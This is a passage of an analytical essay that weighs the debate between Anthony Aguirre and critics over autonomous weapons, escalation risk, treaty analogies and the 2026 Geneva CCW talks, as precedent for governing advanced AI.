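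Bogosian argued that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more expected harm, because many small clashes could do less damage than a few large wars. He noted that body armour also makes war less dangerous for the side that has it, yet nobody opposes it on the grounds that it encourages leaders to fight. This worry is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. Bogosian expected the effect to be small, because states have many reasons to avoid war besides their own soldiers' deaths.

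Aguirre replied that precision was not his main reason to expect wider conflict, and that anonymity and low risk to the attacker mattered too. He thought the American drone programme showed that lower risk leads to more violence, if not yet to more wars. He agreed that it was hard to predict whether small conflicts would increase enough to cancel out the lives saved, but did not see how the lives saved could make up for those lost once large wars were included. Bogosian said that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology. Aguirre agreed, and took this as a reason for precaution.

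Bogosian also saw a contradiction in the argument, and asked why the weapons' users would think them safe if they bring a serious danger of escalation. But a leader can judge correctly that no pilot will die and still misjudge how the other side will respond. A weapon can also be safe for the state that uses it and dangerous for everyone else. Bogosian added that if nobody knew who was behind an attack, the victim might be less likely to retaliate at once.

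The total risk depends on the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If autonomous weapons tripled the number of clashes, each clash would have to be less than a third as likely to escalate for the total risk to fall. Bogosian and Aguirre each emphasised one of these two factors.

### What happens when a drone is lost

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested Bogosian's claim about lost machines by running seven games with 28 players who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He randomly assigned the teams to one of two versions. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in three it was a plane whose four crew members died.

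None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35. Teams that lost a drone joked about it and mostly chose diplomacy, threats or shows of force. Teams that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and two of them would have sent troops into its territory to recover the bodies.

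Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. This held even when the pilot of the crewed plane survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

Real crises show the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million at a time of high tension. The United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the restraint to the aircraft being a drone. These cases differed in other ways too, but together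 with the experiments they give Bogosian's claim good support.

But Lin-Greenberg also found evidence of moral hazard. In another wargame, he showed that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expect less retaliation. He warned that restraint could break down if a state lost drones repeatedly, especially if it had few to spare. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) describes a February 2026 talk in which Lin-Greenberg presented moral hazard and the control of escalation as two separate effects of drones.

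Events in 2025 suggest that both effects are real. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia often flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg concludes that leaders use force in more situations because of drones, but that the resulting confrontations often do not escalate. He does not claim that drones prevent war, and he treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

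That question is central to Aguirre's case. In these experiments and crises, people controlled the drones and had time to decide how to respond when one was lost. The accident Aguirre describes involves weapons that keep fighting before anyone can decide. It might also kill soldiers, and their government would have much the same reason to retaliate as if a pilot had killed them by mistake.

### When weapons act faster than leaders

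The closest test of that scenario is a wargame with AI and autonomous systems that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had, which affects safety, to signal resolve and threaten the other side. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This supports Aguirre's mechanism, but a single exploratory game can only show that such escalation is plausible, not how often it would happen.

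Laird, who also worked on that study, describes how a fast conventional fight could become nuclear. In his hypothetical scenario for around 2030, NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive back a Russian invasion. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks. Its leaders could conclude that NATO was trying to disable those forces and feel pressure to use them while they still could. Laird also warns that a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity could attack during a pause that the enemy meant as an opening for talks.

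Analysts sometimes call a conflict that machines escalate rapidly a "flash war", a term used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Bogosian accepted that quick reactions could make a violent incident grow faster, and compared this to a sudden stock market crash. Such crashes often do not cause recessions, and he expected that sudden firefights often would not cause wars. The comparison is useful because leaders would still have to decide whether to go from a clash between machines to a nuclear attack. Laird's scenario is dangerous because it gives them a reason to decide quickly and based on a mistake.

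Laird and Bogosian also draw opposite conclusions from the weapons' speed. Laird thinks fear of a sudden, crippling attack would push states to strike first, while Bogosian thinks the prospect of an instant response would deter them. Either could be right, depending on how much of a state's force would survive an attack. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* (Horowitz, 2026) similarly argues that the effect of AI in general on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. By this reasoning, autonomous weapons would be most dangerous if they could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, or if the enemy believed they could. Horowitz adds that people may become less likely to trust AI too much as they gain experience with it.

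Other recent work has replaced the leaders with AI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate. This matters for governments that let AI advise them in a crisis, but it is little help in judging a drone with a narrow task. A better test of Aguirre's claim would compare the same crisis with and without autonomous weapons on both sides. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used part of such a design. Teams playing American security officials set rules of engagement for an AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers randomly varied what each team learned about the weapon.

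Simmons-Edler, Badman and other machine-learning researchers restated Aguirre's argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a position paper for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, and that between evenly matched rivals this makes small clashes more likely, some of which could grow. Their argument does not require very advanced AI. They favour limits over a ban, whereas Aguirre would prohibit some classes of weapon outright. The paper makes the threshold argument more clearly than Aguirre did, but Lin-Greenberg's results challenge its second step, from small clashes to large ones.

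### When stability is the danger

Aguirre treats international stability as a protection against catastrophe. Michael Aird, the EA Forum reader who raised the danger of lasting global totalitarianism, agreed that war and instability could be important risk factors, but he hesitated to treat political stability as always good. A totalitarian regime that controlled the world indefinitely would probably count as an existential catastrophe under the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's definitions. Weapons that made autocracies more secure could therefore reduce one existential risk while increasing another. Aird was cautious about the size of this danger, and the only numerical estimates he knew of were the economist Bryan Caplan's.

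Bogosian shared the worry about autocracy, but he thought automation could also weaken a regime. Soldiers who operate artillery or warships can guard a palace in an emergency, so a military that replaced them with automated systems such as air-defence guns would have fewer people to send against a crowd. This argument is weaker for the anti-personnel weapons that most concern Aguirre, since a weapon that can pick out and kill individuals could do the guards' work.

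Bogosian expected that governments with autonomous weapons would probably kill somewhat fewer of their own unarmed citizens. Machines would not rape or take revenge, and he thought the people who carried out the worst mass killings had rarely objected to their orders. But a ruler with obedient machines would be safe from the kind of mutiny Bogosian had cited in Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia. Aguirre's formula leaves out this danger because it counts only deaths in war, and a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow might never have to fight a war.

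## Whether a ban is achievable and would help to govern advanced AI

Aguirre puts AGI first in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, ahead of mass killing and war. He calls governing autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. This claim could be true even if the weapons proved less deadly or less destabilising than he fears. But it holds only if governments reach an agreement, or at least learn something useful from trying. Six years later, they have not agreed on any binding rules.

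### Why the weapons could be practice

Aguirre lists seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Rivals have reasons to race in both fields, and racing is dangerous. Militaries and national governments are certain to be involved in weapons and may well become involved in AGI. Both fields involve secrecy and information that is risky to publish. Both raise hard questions about responsibility, and people in both fields may be unable to predict or control what their systems do. The danger comes at first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence.

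He writes most about arms races, which he calls "very easy to lose, but very difficult to win". A country loses if it falls behind or if the competition leaves everyone in greater danger. Similarly, companies or states that fear coming second in AGI will neglect safety.

Engineers can build a weapon that kills effectively long before they can build one that obeys international law, and Aguirre suspects that obeying the law may require AGI. AI safety researchers worry about the same gap between what a system can do and whether it behaves acceptably. Aguirre hopes that people who build or buy autonomous weapons will learn not to assume that AI does what they want by default, and that this caution will spread to other kinds of AI.

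Aguirre argues that bodies such as the OECD deliberately leave military questions out of their work on AI because this makes agreement easier. They therefore gain no experience with military and geopolitical power, which would dominate the worst kind of race to AGI. He thinks the habits and institutions for handling such a race are unlikely to appear quickly, so governments should start building them by working on an easier problem.

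Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate. When AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got the most support. In one public survey, 61% of respondents opposed the weapons and 22% favoured them, and in a European poll 73% supported a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both polls, and Aguirre warned that the public knew little about the subject and could easily change its mind. He also saw little resistance from industry, since few if any arms makers were yet earning money from the weapons a treaty might prohibit.

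Readers questioned two of these points. One cited a survey in which AI researchers were more willing to work for the US Department of Defense than the public debate suggested. Aguirre replied that the survey had not asked about autonomous weapons and that very few people had responded. Another reader doubted his suggestion that arms makers could profit from defences against the weapons, arguing that a ban would shrink the market for those defences. Aguirre conceded that this was probably true, but said it mattered more that most companies would lose only possible future sales.

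### Knowing that cooperation is better

Aguirre wrote that an agreement would set a precedent "by recognizing" that coordination serves each participant's interests. Michael Aird objected that a lack of recognition isn't what prevents coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two countries would rather arm regardless of what the other does, but both would prefer neither arming to both arming. The two governments can fully understand this and still arm.

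Replying as aaguirre, Aguirre agreed that the key problem is to create a mechanism through which cooperation can arise and remain stable. This raises the standard a weapons treaty must meet to be useful for governing AGI. Governments would learn little about restraining each other's AI projects from a treaty that only recorded good intentions, and more from one with working inspections or a reliable way to trace an attack to its source.

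Such a mechanism would be hard to build. Another EA Forum reader expected states to distrust one another's compliance, because secret work on autonomous weapons seemed easier than secret work on chemical or nuclear weapons. Much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, which inspectors cannot count the way they count missiles. Secret AI projects pose a similar problem, so solving it for weapons would be valuable practice. But the difficulty of verification also makes autonomous weapons a harder first case than Aguirre suggested.

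Bogosian questioned whether a ban would be a good rehearsal for governing advanced AI. He wanted governments to prepare to develop AGI safely rather than to ban it, and thought that banning all autonomous weapons would deprive them of a chance to practise. Aguirre, who did not want such a broad ban, answered that militaries could still practise on non-lethal systems and on defences, and that other fields, such as the courts, would offer practice in choosing which life-and-death decisions to delegate.

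Bogosian also thought governments would find it easier to agree on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cares about a treaty on internet connectivity, and that the point was to show that states can agree on something that matters to their militaries. But the more a weapon matters to militaries, the harder they will resist giving it up. To avoid this problem, Aguirre proposed starting with slaughterbots, which he considered of little use to major powers. Bogosian granted that in 2020 AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for agreement, but predicted that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

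### Whether a poor treaty would do harm

Ben Pace doubted that a treaty about warfare would apply to AGI. He saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science, engineering or profitable services. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible, and wrote that the weapons work would then be less relevant and civilian bodies such as the OECD would matter more. But he added that nobody knew which future to expect, so it made sense to plan for several. Commercial companies now lead the development of general AI, so Pace's scenario looks more likely than it did then.

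Pace also doubted that anyone could write a rule that worked. A common proposal is to require a "human in the loop" who must approve each attack. Pace imagined someone in an office who presses "confirm" every time without understanding the trade-offs the software has made. He compared writing such a rule to banning fake news from social media feeds, which sounds simple until someone has to define fake news. Aguirre accepted the comparison and agreed that an outright ban on fake news would be unworkable, but he said that the experts FLI had brought together to discuss weapons had produced many good ideas.

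Pace worried about goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If a group won a costly and pointless rule on military machine learning, AI companies would expect more of the same and resist later rules, including good ones. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill towards international agreements was limited. He expected each agreement to provide precedents and mechanisms for the next, though he allowed that treaty-making might work more like a legislature, where a party has limited political capital. If he had to choose, he would take a sensible treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons.

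Oliver Habryka argued more broadly that international rules have to be simple and hard to evade, because the parties do not trust one another, and that many problems are too complicated for such rules. He added that governments rarely repeal bad rules. He thought FLI had assumed, without showing it, that good legislation existed in this area. He also thought the rehearsal argument could count against a ban. If people will trust AI safety advocates to design rules for AGI only after seeing them choose their targets well, advocates who choose a bad first target will lose trust they need later.

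Aguirre replied that armies will have rules about autonomous weapons whether or not outsiders help set them, and that some good rules, such as forgoing autonomous weapons of mass destruction, make much less sense for a country acting alone. Habryka answered that one can still distinguish a world with more regulation from one with less. Aguirre then argued that the right comparison was with arms control, in which states promise not to make or use certain weapons, rather than with industrial regulation. He thought a well-designed agreement would have mild downsides at worst, while the lack of one could lead to extremely bad outcomes.

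That last argument works for a narrow ban on slaughterbots, which would put little burden on civilian industry. It is weaker for rules that cover navigation software, since drone makers and farmers use the same code. Habryka's request for a specific text was reasonable in either case. Neither side had evidence about goodwill, and little has emerged since.

### Which treaty it would resemble

Aguirre's preferred model is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. He credits it with making the world more stable and with sparing the biotechnology industry a reputation for creating horrifying weapons. Nearly every country has joined, including the United States, Russia and China. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing. The convention is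 therefore a good precedent for stigmatising a weapon, but it doesn't show how to build a stable mechanism, which Aird and Aguirre agreed was the hard part.

Aguirre also cited the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Habryka was surprised to see it listed as an obvious success. Legal experts he had interviewed a few years earlier had called it ambiguous and had not expected it to last, and he thought it made property rights on asteroids or the Moon almost impossible. Another commenter replied that the treaty was written before anyone had landed on the Moon, and blamed later governments for not updating it. Habryka answered that this failure was predictable, because laws are much harder to remove than to pass. He accepted that the treaty had probably helped to keep weapons out of space. That matters more for Aguirre's case, because two hostile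 superpowers agreed to it during the Cold War, although neither badly needed the weapons it banned.

Bogosian suggested the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel land mines, as a comparison, and doubted that it had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre called this the wrong analogy, though he thought the treaty had done good. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some members decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn, and Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations.

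Which model applies depends mainly on how useful the weapon is. States gave up germ weapons and orbiting bombs fairly easily because they had better weapons. Mines are cheap and effective against infantry, and countries that feared an invasion readopted them. In 2020 one could still argue that small anti-personnel drones belonged with germ weapons. Since then they have become the main cause of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which makes them look much more like mines. People still pilot most of these drones, so a state could in principle keep them and give up only autonomy, but jamming gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy too.

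### Stigma and the democracies

The Ottawa withdrawals are relevant to Bogosian's worry that stigma would weaken only the democracies that took it seriously. Aguirre replied that a state must be willing to forgo a weapon before it can agree to a ban. Bogosian answered that some weapons are so bad that a country should renounce them even if other countries do not, while others are bad enough to justify a treaty but not to justify giving them up alone. Aguirre held that a country should be willing to refrain from something wrong whatever others do, although a shared agreement would be "far, far better".

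Public opposition to autonomous weapons has not faded. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 94% of British respondents to a poll for FLI supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, and "control" is easier to support than a "ban". Earlier Ipsos polling also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries.

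Yet this opinion has not made the democracies disarm. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules in November 2026. Bogosian overestimated how much stigma would restrain governments, and Aguirre may have overestimated how much it would push them towards a treaty.

### What happened in Geneva

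The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block one. In December 2021, according to the campaign group UNA-UK, a small group of states that included Britain, the United States, India and Russia used this rule to stop progress towards regulation. By then, 66 countries had explicitly called for a binding instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called on states to conclude one by 2026.

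Support had grown by then. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that in September 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, favoured moving to negotiations. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, which helps explain why it got so many more votes.

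Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

Russia objected to the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

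In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) gives a campaigner's account of the last night. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Under the text at about 2:00 on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

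The Associated Press reported on 21 November that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules (KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A binding treaty remains possible, but Russia and the United States can each still veto one.

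The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given up on the forum. In FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". He also said that slaughterbots were already killing civilians, a stronger claim than most reporting makes. NPR describes the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous and still controlled remotely by people. The Associated Press cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances.

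States have at least two other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties (at least 65) can have the UN convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough if they all agreed to use Article 8. The General Assembly could also take over, and 96 states attended its informal consultations on the subject in May 2025.

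Either route could produce a treaty without the states that matter most to Aguirre's argument. The Ottawa Treaty began this way, when governments took negotiations outside the CCW because it had not banned land mines. A new treaty might still stigmatise the weapons and restrain the smaller states whose drones worry Aguirre more than terrorists' drones do. But it would give the United States, Russia and China little practice in restraining one another, which they would need to govern AGI.

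### The assumptions of 2020

Aguirre's claim about industry is weaker now because companies sell autonomous guidance for drones in large numbers, and a strict treaty would cost them real sales. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at FLI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. This easy access makes rules more urgent but also harder to enforce.

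American policy has moved further from a ban. In 2020 Aguirre thought it ironic that the United States largely disallowed fully autonomous lethal weapons for itself while opposing a treaty that would bind its rivals. He noted that some people read the policy differently, and the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review such weapons but does not prohibit them. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

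A dispute earlier that year supports Aguirre's view that the weapons and advanced AI raise the same questions. The Pentagon wanted to use the models of Anthropic, a leading AI company, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule the weapons out in principle. Pace was right that civilian companies would build the most capable systems, but the military still wanted to use them. A restriction in one company's contract does not bind its competitors, so the episode also shows why Aguirre wanted governments to agree on the limits.

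### Aguirre's later proposals

Aguirre's plans for AGI now rely much less on a weapons treaty. In a later EA Forum comment about FLI's call to pause the training of the largest AI models, he wrote that a pause should end only when developers have shown that the risk is gone. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AGI and superintelligence for now. It proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, stricter liability for developers, and safety standards that rise with a system's capabilities. Governments could adopt all of these without first agreeing on weapons. In their earlier argument, Bogosian had assumed that nobody wanted to prepare for a ban on AGI. Aguirre now wants something close to one, and a successful ban on a class of AI weapons would be a more useful precedent for that than for the safe development Bogosian had in mind.

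Other AI agreements have so far gone ahead without that precedent. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. It left national defence out of the treaty, much as Aguirre had said civilian institutions tend to do. By late September 2026, heads of state had issued a joint call for control of the most advanced AI models, two months before the Geneva conference failed to agree on binding rules for weapons.
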